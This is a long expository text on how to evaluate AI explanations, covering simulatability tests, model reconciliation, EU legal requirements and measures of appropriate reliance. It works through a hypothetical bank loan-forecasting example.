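The easiest approach is to ask people whether they understand. The satisfaction scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has seven statements, which users rate from 1 to 5 after working with the system. The statements cover whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed, complete and useful, and whether the user now knows how the system works, how to use it and how accurate it is. A separate checklist contains nearly the same statements, but other researchers answer yes or no to each to judge the explanation before users see it. Neither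 instrument tests understanding, and according to the paper, people can feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong.

In their loan experiment, He and colleagues suspected this kind of overconfidence, which Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. One sign of it is that people become less confident when they have to explain a system or use what they know about it. A loan officer who has read a dozen attributions may feel that she knows how the AI works, but she may feel less sure when someone asks what it would forecast for an applicant with three missed payments and large savings.

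*Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) reports two studies of this illusion, one with 40 people who thought aloud with a moderator present and one with 107 crowd workers. Participants saw feature attributions and rated their own understanding several times. Between ratings, they explained the system in their own words and predicted its behaviour. In both studies, the average rating fell as the tests went on.

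A hard test can lower people's ratings of their understanding even if their confidence was justified, so a fall in ratings doesn't prove that they were overconfident. Stronger evidence is that participants who relied on quick judgement rated their understanding higher and were more confident in their predictions than those who reasoned analytically, even though they spent less time on the task and did worse on the tests. A bank that relied on ratings would have misjudged which participants understood the system better.

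### Forward simulation

Simulatability is how well a user can predict the system's output after seeing explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the user predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a change to the input.

In their original version of forward simulation, the user also sees an explanation for the very input in question. This often gives the answer away. The attribution for the $20,000 loan ends with a total of 64, so the officer only has to check whether 64 is more than 50. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. With loans, their procedure would run as follows:

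1. The officer studies 16 past applications, with the true outcomes and the AI's forecasts but no explanations.
2. She predicts the AI's forecast for 32 new applications, without looking back at the examples.
3. She studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. She predicts the forecasts for the same 32 applications again.

Suppose the bank's officers predict 62 percent of the forecasts correctly in step 2 and 71 percent in step 4. The explanation's score is the gain, 71 − 62 = 9 percentage points. The 71 percent alone would be misleading, since the officers could already predict 62 percent correctly from the examples.

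A gain of 9 points means more when there was little room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the gain by the largest possible gain. For the loan officers, this is 9 / (100 − 62), or 24 percent, so the explanations eliminated about a quarter of the wrong predictions. The result becomes unstable when people predict almost perfectly without explanations, because the denominator is close to zero.

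Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. But the officers also see the examples and attempt the questions a second time, which could improve their scores even without explanations. A control group that repeats every step without explanations would show how much the repetition helps. If that group improved from 62 to 65 percent, the explanations would account for only 6 of the 9 points.

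### Counterfactual simulation

In the counterfactual version, the officer sees the file for the $20,000 loan and the forecast of default. She predicts what the AI would forecast if the applicant had missed no payments. Then she sees the explanation of the original forecast and answers again. The attribution gives missed payments 25 points, and without the missed payments, the AI would forecast repayment.

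The effects of other changes are harder to predict. The attribution does not show how many of the 25 points would remain if the applicant had missed one payment instead of two. If half remained, the forecast would be about 52 percent and the label would still be "default". A test that only removes whole factors would therefore make attributions look more useful than they are.

The test also needs enough changes that alter the forecast. Otherwise, the officer could score well by repeating the original answer every time. Hase and Bansal chose changes that had an even chance of altering the output, so this strategy would be right only half the time. Counterfactual tests also strain memory less than forward tests, because the explanation and the question appear together. In Hase and Bansal's forward tests, some participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples.

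### When knowledge of the task passes for knowledge of the system

An officer with good judgement can do well at forward simulation without knowing anything about the AI. Suppose she is right about who will repay 90 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she gives her own forecasts as her predictions of the AI's output, she matches it when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of cases) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent). Her score is 74 percent, higher than that of the officers who studied the explanations.

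Subtracting the score without explanations removes this advantage, because she would get 74 percent in both rounds. But if she keeps predicting that the AI's forecasts will match her own, her gain will be zero even if the explanations are excellent. To solve this, Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs and made sure they knew this. The officer's own forecasts would then match the AI's in only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 percent of cases, so she would have to learn something about the AI to do better.

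Balancing the cases works less well if the user tends to make the same mistakes as the system. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this when they used language models in place of people to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The models often scored above 70 percent when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so a model that classified every case correctly would have scored 50 percent. To reach 70 percent, a model had to match at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed the models' predictions only slightly.

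Hiding the names of the classes created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" so that the models could no longer answer from general knowledge. They then added a sham explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It outscored every real explanation they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. The researchers recommend including such a sham in any test of this kind and using more cases where the system is wrong.

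Human users may also share a system's mistakes. For example, the bank's officers and its AI have both learned from the bank's loans, so they may misjudge the same applicants. Neither balancing the cases nor measuring the gain is enough alone, so it is safer to do both.

### Which explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some participants predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive or negative, and others predicted whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw each kind of explanation. The two left columns group the answers by topic (film reviews or income), and the two right columns group the same answers by type of test.

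| Explanation | Income | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rule | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar case | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Step-by-step path to a different output | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because with 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation worked. The margins of error were also wide, around 8 to 13 points either way. The study is therefore weak evidence about which explanation is best, and the others may still have moderate benefits. It does suggest that none of them makes a model easy to predict.

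The combined explanation received some of the highest ratings but brought no clear benefit. Ratings generally were poor predictors of whether an explanation helped. For film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction.

One of the failures shows why a true explanation may not help. The model had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and according to the rule, the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce that output. Participants then had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so participants couldn't use it to predict the output for the new version, which the model classified as negative. Similarly, the bank's rule covers only people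 with at least two missed payments, so users can't use it to predict what happens to someone with one.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Officers who can predict the AI seem likely to be better at spotting its errors too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the model's predictions were the same in every group for all but one apartment.

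In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Participants who were given a model guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. The simulation error was the difference between their guess and the model's prediction. It was lowest for people who could see the two-feature formula and highest for people who could see the eight-feature formula, who did worse than those who saw no formula. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) likewise found that 1,000 participants predicted a model's output less accurately as the number of operations needed to run it rose.

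Understanding the simple model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although both groups would have done better by copying their model's predictions. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't.

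The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer did any harm. This left two possible explanations for the earlier results. The formula might have distracted people from the odd layout, or they might have correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price and let that number influence their own estimate.

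In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the model without first guessing its prediction. Showing the formula was still harmful, so people's guesses cannot fully explain the harm. Some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, showing or hiding the formula made essentially no difference, which supports the idea that the formula had distracted people. A loan officer who is busy adding up points might overlook a note that the applicant missed both payments while in hospital.

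The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model, and each experiment had only one or two apartments with such an extreme layout, all invented by the researchers. But the harm appeared in three of the four experiments, and the fourth suggests a reason for the exception. A good score on a prediction test therefore does not guarantee that users will notice the system's mistakes, so researchers have to measure that separately.

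### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

Language models can answer an unlimited range of questions, so researchers have to decide which ones to use when testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) chose questions based on the explanation itself. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation, and asked people which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They discarded questions for which it implied none.

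Call the remaining set of questions C*. For a question x′ in this set, let h(x′) be the answer that a person infers and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Chen and colleagues define two scores:

precision = the share of questions in C* for which h(x′) = o(x′)

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

Suppose a language model explains that it forecasts default for anyone with two missed payments in a year. Researchers create ten altered loan files, eight of which still have two missed payments, so the explanation implies that the model will forecast default for those eight. If it does so for six of them, precision is 75 percent. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of the eight files, measured from 0 to 1. If the average similarity is 0.7, generality is 0.3. A set with more varied incomes, jobs and loan sizes might have an average similarity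 of 0.4, and so a generality of 0.6. An explanation needs both precision and generality, because one that covers only near-copies of the original file can be precise but of little use.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required combining several facts. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then denied that it was hard to find pork belly there. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than a justification written afterwards. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01), although people agreed moderately with one another about plausibility (0.39).

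These precision scores do not show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), measure this by asking for two predictions. The predictor makes the first after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and the second after also seeing the explanation.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations helped by stating a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Others led people away from a correct first guess. One participant read a comparison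 between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth found much larger gains when language models made the predictions, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on questions people had also answered, the models' predictions matched the human ones only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied. Gains measured with models are therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

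In the largest recent study, models made all the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, eliminating 11 to 37 percent of errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers contain some information that other models could not supply.

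But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for explanations of models' mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. The study used five predictors of different strengths, and the models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

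An explanation that makes a model perfectly predictable does not show that the model behaves well. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. If the model explains this policy accurately, users can predict every refusal, even though the policy is bad.

Mayne and colleagues and *Would this change your answer?* may have reached different results because they used different tasks. A loan file has a fixed set of features, like the cases Mayne and colleagues used, so a language model's explanations of its loan forecasts may well help people predict the model. But a loan officer is most likely to want an explanation when a forecast looks strange, and the models' own explanations failed to help when their behaviour was strange.

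## Putting the explanation in terms the user already has

A loan officer finds a forecast strange when her mental model of the AI led her to expect a different one. An explanation can resolve this only if it uses terms she understands and addresses the error in her mental model.

### Familiar names and concepts

Engineers prepare data to suit the model. The loan system may receive income as a rescaled logarithm and the bank branch as twelve columns of zeros and ones. An attribution to "inc_log_std = −0.8" may be faithful, but the loan officer can't use it. Zytek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that a model is only as interpretable as its features, so even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its inputs are obscure. They recommend converting the inputs back into a form users can work with, and consider this step as essential as preparing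 the data for the model. For the loan file, that could mean turning −0.8 back into $48,000 a year and adding the contributions of the twelve branch columns to get one figure for "branch".

Some models have no inputs that a person would name. If the bank's system read 900 raw card transactions, a list of the most important ones would tell the officer little. In 2018, Kim and colleagues developed TCAV, a method that instead tests whether a model uses a concept. To test "irregular income", researchers would collect accounts with irregular income and a random set of other accounts, record the model's internal activity for both, and fit a boundary that separates them. The direction across this boundary represents the concept. For each applicant labelled "default", the researchers would then calculate whether a small shift in that direction would raise the forecast. If it would for 80 of 100 applicants,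 the concept would score 0.8.

The score depends on the examples. If most of the accounts with irregular income belonged to young people, the direction might partly stand for age, and the officer would have no way of knowing.

### Answering the contrast the user has in mind

The question "Why default?" often implies a comparison. The officer may be thinking of an applicant from last week who had also missed two payments, but for whom the AI forecast repayment. Suppose that applicant's attribution was 20 points for the average applicant, +25 for missed payments, +2 for loan size and −5 for savings, a total of 42. The current applicant's total is 64. Of the 22-point difference, 12 points come from loan size and 10 from the new job. Missed payments contribute the most to the current forecast, but they don't explain the difference because both applicants had missed two.

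Which explanation is most useful depends on the contrast the user has in mind. If the officer wants to know why the AI would not forecast repayment for this applicant, the counterfactual with a $12,000 loan is more useful. Designers can guess the contrast or let users state it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets users state it for planning software, which works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It turns a user's question about an alternative into an extra constraint on the planning problem. Someone who asks why a delivery route avoids the bridge can then compare it with the best route that crosses the bridge.

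Contrastive explanations have a reputation for being intuitive. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. They surveyed 839 people in the United States online and analysed responses from 698 of them. They randomly assigned each person to one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a predicted delay on the way to a meeting, good or bad medical news, or good or bad film recommendations. Everyone then read six explanations of the decision in random order and ranked them. In the loan scenario, the applicant had a good credit record but no job.

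| Explanation | Content in the loan scenario |
|---|---|
| Complete | All the factors, including credit history, savings, employment, sex and marital status |
| Counterfactual | The job and income that would have led to approval |
| Contrast with another person | An approved customer who had a job and a higher income |
| Contrast with the past | The applicant's own approval two years earlier, when she had a job |
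| Similar case, brief | The main differences from a similar customer whom the bank also refused |
| Similar case, full | A detailed description of a similar customer whom the bank also refused |

With all scenarios combined, people ranked the complete explanation highest for sufficient detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. The brief similar case came last on all five, and counterfactuals came second to last for detail and understandability. In the loan scenario, however, the counterfactual and the contrast with an approved customer were the most popular. The contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation in the delay scenario, as did the contrast with another person in the bad medical news scenario.

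People also disagreed about comparisons. Of the 77 who mentioned them in their written comments, 13 wanted none and 14 disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people.

The study is good evidence that including a contrast does not automatically make an explanation popular. It is weaker evidence about the effect of contrast itself, because the complete explanation also contained more information than the contrastive ones. Participants only imagined receiving a decision, and nobody tested what they understood. They may also have underrated counterfactuals in their rankings, as participants did in their ratings in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

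### Model reconciliation

An explanation that lists every factor will repeat much that the officer already knows. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to select only the information the user lacks. They developed it for robots and other planning systems, which had usually justified a plan using their own model of the task. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a soliloquy because it ignored what the listener believed.

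In model reconciliation, the system holds two models. One is its own model of the task, S, which contains the starting point, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. The other is U, an estimate of the user's version of S. The system's plan p has the lowest possible cost in S. If a cheaper plan exists in U, the user will find p puzzling. An explanation E is a set of corrections to U, and it is complete if

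cost of p in (U + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (U + E).

The system's choice is then also the best one in the user's corrected model. The minimal explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections. Every correction must agree with S, so the system may omit facts but not invent them.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that carries a block to another location. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. If every action costs 1, the plan costs 4. The user thinks the robot can move at any time, so she expects a plan that costs 3. She is missing three facts:

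- A: the robot must tuck its arm before moving.
- B: the robot must lower its torso before moving.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

With only three facts, we can check every possible explanation by hand.

| Corrections | Cheapest way to prepare for the move, in the user's model | Total cost | Is the robot's plan best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No preparation | 3 | No, it costs 4 |
| **A** | Tuck arm | 4 | **Yes** |
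| B | Lower torso | 4 | No, the torso seems to stay up |
| C | No preparation | 3 | No, it costs 4 |
| A and B | Tuck arm, then lower torso | 5 | No, the torso seems to stay up |
| A and C | Tuck arm | 4 | Yes |
| B and C | Tuck arm or lower torso | 4 | Yes, tied |
| A, B and C | Tuck arm | 4 | Yes |

The minimal explanation is A alone. But if the user later reads fact B in the manual, she will expect a separate step to lower the torso, and the plan will stop making sense. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, which stays complete whatever other true facts the user learns. The smallest monotonic explanations here contain two facts, either A and C or B and C.

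These two explanations contain the same number of corrections, so we can't choose between them by counting. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

Selection can make explanations much shorter, though this depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated users by deleting random facts from the system's model. In a block-stacking task with ten missing facts, minimal explanations contained two or three facts and monotonic ones three to five. In a logistics task with five missing facts, minimal explanations still contained four or five. Finding a minimal explanation was also slow. In the block-stacking task, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three missing facts and up to 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) with ten.

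### When the estimate of the user is wrong

Suppose the user already knew fact B, but the system's estimate of what she knows did not include it. The system would give her fact A and calculate that the explanation had succeeded, even though the plan makes no sense to her given both A and B.

Model reconciliation can also work at the bank, since *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that it doesn't depend on how the models are represented. For a loan, we can replace "best plan" with "forecast" and look for the fewest corrections that would lead the officer to expect the AI's answer.

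| Points for | AI | Officer, as estimated | Officer, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payments | +25 | +10 | +10 |
| Loan size | +14 | +14 | +14 |
| Short time in job | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | −5 | −5 | −15 |
| Total | 64, default | 39, repay | 29, repay |

According to the estimate, one correction is enough. If the officer learns that missed payments add 25 points instead of 10, her total should rise from 39 to 54, above the threshold of 50. Her total actually rises from 29 to 44, so she still expects repayment. A monotonic explanation would not prevent this, because it only protects against true facts that she learns later, and this error comes from her false belief about savings, which the estimate left out.

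Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the user's model is known. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because users don't want to spell out everything they believe. It instead uses a language model to predict the relevant differences from the user's question. This removes the need to write down a full model of the user, but the prediction can be wrong too.

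*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes another solution, an explanation that works for several possible users, which researchers call conformant. In the loan example, correcting the points for both missed payments and time in the job would bring the estimated officer's score to 64 and the real officer's to 54, so both would expect default. Such an explanation is longer, and grows further as the designers become less certain about the user.

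A dialogue can replace some of the guessing. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) lets either the person or the robot start one, on the grounds that neither is likely to begin with a complete model. A two-way dialogue suits the bank too, because the officer may know something that isn't in the file, such as that the applicant missed the payments while in hospital.

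*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) goes further and rejects models of the user for handing tasks over between people and AI systems, arguing that such a model would rest on an estimate nobody can verify. This objection seems weaker for software that the same officers use every day. The bank can ask an officer what she expects before she sees the forecast, and use a simulation test afterwards to check whether the explanation corrected her mental model.

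Even an accurate estimate of what users know may not predict what puzzles them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, asked 27 people to play the commander of a rescue robot in a damaged building. Using an outdated map, players judged whether the robot's route was the best one. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map. Even when the route was the best one on their own map, they asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The method assumes that users can work out the best plan as well as the software can, and evidently they can't always. Players also had reason to be cautious, because under the rules they could lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route.

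The same paper considers a robot that avoids explanations by doing what the user expects. On average, the robot's best route cost 5.5 and its explanation needed 2.5 corrections. A compromise route cost 8.5 and needed one correction, while the route people expected cost 16 and needed none. A robot on a longer route still reaches its destination, so this trade can be worthwhile when communication is difficult. A loan system should never make this trade, because changing a forecast to match what the officer expects would defeat the purpose of having one.

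### Familiar explanations can hide faults

Every way of making an explanation familiar can also make it less faithful to the model. Someone may label a pattern inside the model "irregular income" when it mostly tracks age. Adding up related inputs can hide an odd one, such as when the points for applying on a Monday are counted under "application details". Showing only some of the factors can mislead users even when everything in the explanation is true.

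Suppose the AI gives a Monday applicant a total of 74 points: 20 as the average, 25 for missed payments, 14 for loan size, −5 for savings and 20 for the day of the week. The officer thinks missed payments add only 15 points and has never heard of the Monday effect, so she expects 44. Correcting her belief about missed payments brings her to 54, and telling her about Mondays instead brings her to 64. Either correction is a minimal explanation. If the bank chooses the one that officers accept more readily, she will learn about missed payments but not about the Monday defect. This applicant would get the same label on any other day, but applying on a Monday would move someone at 40 percent from "repay" to "default".

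The survey by Ahn and colleagues suggests that users would encourage this choice. In written comments, 135 of the 698 participants judged explanations by whether they mentioned factors the participants considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, several approved of explanations that cited unemployment or income because they already believed these factors were decisive, though they could not check whether the factors had decided the imaginary case. Judging explanations by plausibility has this problem, and even an honest attempt to use the user's own terms can introduce it.

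But familiar language can also expose a fault, as it did when the officer objected to the points for Monday. Some of Ahn and colleagues' participants likewise objected when explanations mentioned sex, age or marital status, which they considered irrelevant to the decision. A label such as "latent factor 3" would have given them little basis for objecting.

This reply is convincing as long as designers adapt the wording to the user and take the content from the model. When two explanations are equally short, the bank could choose the one that corrects the larger error in the officer's mental model, which here is the 20 points for Mondays. It could also add a line for whatever the explanation leaves out, such as "other factors: +20", so the officer knows to ask. Concept labels need a separate check. If the explanation cites irregular income, engineers can give the model the same account with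 steady pay and see whether the forecast falls. The reply is weakest for faults nobody has found, because a designer who doesn't know that a pattern correlates with age can't explain that in plain words.

### What European law requires

European law requires explanations to be both intelligible and accurate. The main ruling is Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, the court handling the enforcement asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet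 had to do in practice.

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" also appear to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the system. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

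The EU's AI Act has separate rules for people who use an AI system at work and people affected by its decisions. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text of the rules for the first group. High-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, must be transparent enough for organisations such as the bank "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Their instructions must be complete, correct and comprehensible, and must state the system's accuracy and limitations. This comes close to requiring understanding and appropriate reliance, but the article doesn't require anyone to test either with users.

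Article 13 does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could use an old system for years without being subject to these rules.

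The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person, such as a loan applicant, the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It includes decisions an organisation bases on an AI's output, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. It covers most of the uses in Annex III, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR provides an equivalent right.

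The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone it, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Before then, a rejected applicant who wants an explanation has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision counts as automated.

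## Measuring appropriate reliance

An explanation can use the loan officer's own terms and correct her mental model, yet still lead her to accept a bad forecast. Researchers have to look for this in her decisions, because her opinion of the AI doesn't reliably predict how she uses it.

### Trust, agreement and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so an officer can trust the AI without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

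In one experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, those who saw highlights switched to the AI's answer 39 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the others. The two groups reported about the same trust in the AI, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference in behaviour.

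*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's ratings of their willingness to rely on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether people followed the AI only when they should have.

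Counting how often people agree with the AI has the same weakness. Suppose an officer decides 100 loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's forecasts. Before she sees the forecasts, she and the AI are both right on 35 applications and both wrong on 15. Only the AI is right on 30, and only the officer is right on 20. The officer alone therefore gets 55 right, and the AI alone gets 65. We assume she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, so her score can change only on the 50 applications where they disagree.

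If she switches to the AI's answer in 33 of those disagreements, her final decisions match the AI's in 83 of the 100 cases. How many she gets right depends on which 33 she chooses:

| How she chooses | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As well as possible | 30 | 3 | 83% | 82 |
| Slightly better than at random | 21 | 12 | 83% | 64 |
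| As badly as possible | 13 | 20 | 83% | 48 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Eight of them reported the rate of agreement, and eight reported the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which people changed to the AI's answer. The switch rate is 66 percent in every row of the table, so it can't separate good reliance from bad either.

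### Eight combinations and three vocabularies

The officer's first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how three groups of researchers label them. Under the traditional view, researchers compare only the AI's advice with the final answer. Under the appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, they consider only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. Under the dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, they assess whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

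The last column shows how the labels apply to the 100 loans. Without an explanation, the officer adopts the AI's answer in 21 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own in 8 of the 20 where only she is right. With an explanation, the first count rises to 27 and the second falls to 4.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Loans without / with explanation |
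|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 15 / 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance | 0 / 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 9 / 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 21 / 27 |
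| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 12 / 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 / 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance | 0 / 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 35 / 35 |

An officer who replaces her wrong answer with the AI's right one shows appropriate reliance in the traditional vocabulary and "beneficial overreliance" in the dominance vocabulary. The disagreement about the top row is about substance as well as wording. When the officer and the AI make the same mistake, it counts as overreliance in the traditional view, even though she would have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI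 or on herself. They add that there is an ethical difference between the AI leading someone into an error and the person being unable to solve the case alone.

However, excluding these cases can hide how the AI contributed to a mistake. An officer who is unsure about an application might have phoned the applicant's employer if the AI had not confirmed her wrong first answer. A study that records only her answers before and after the AI's advice would not show this effect.

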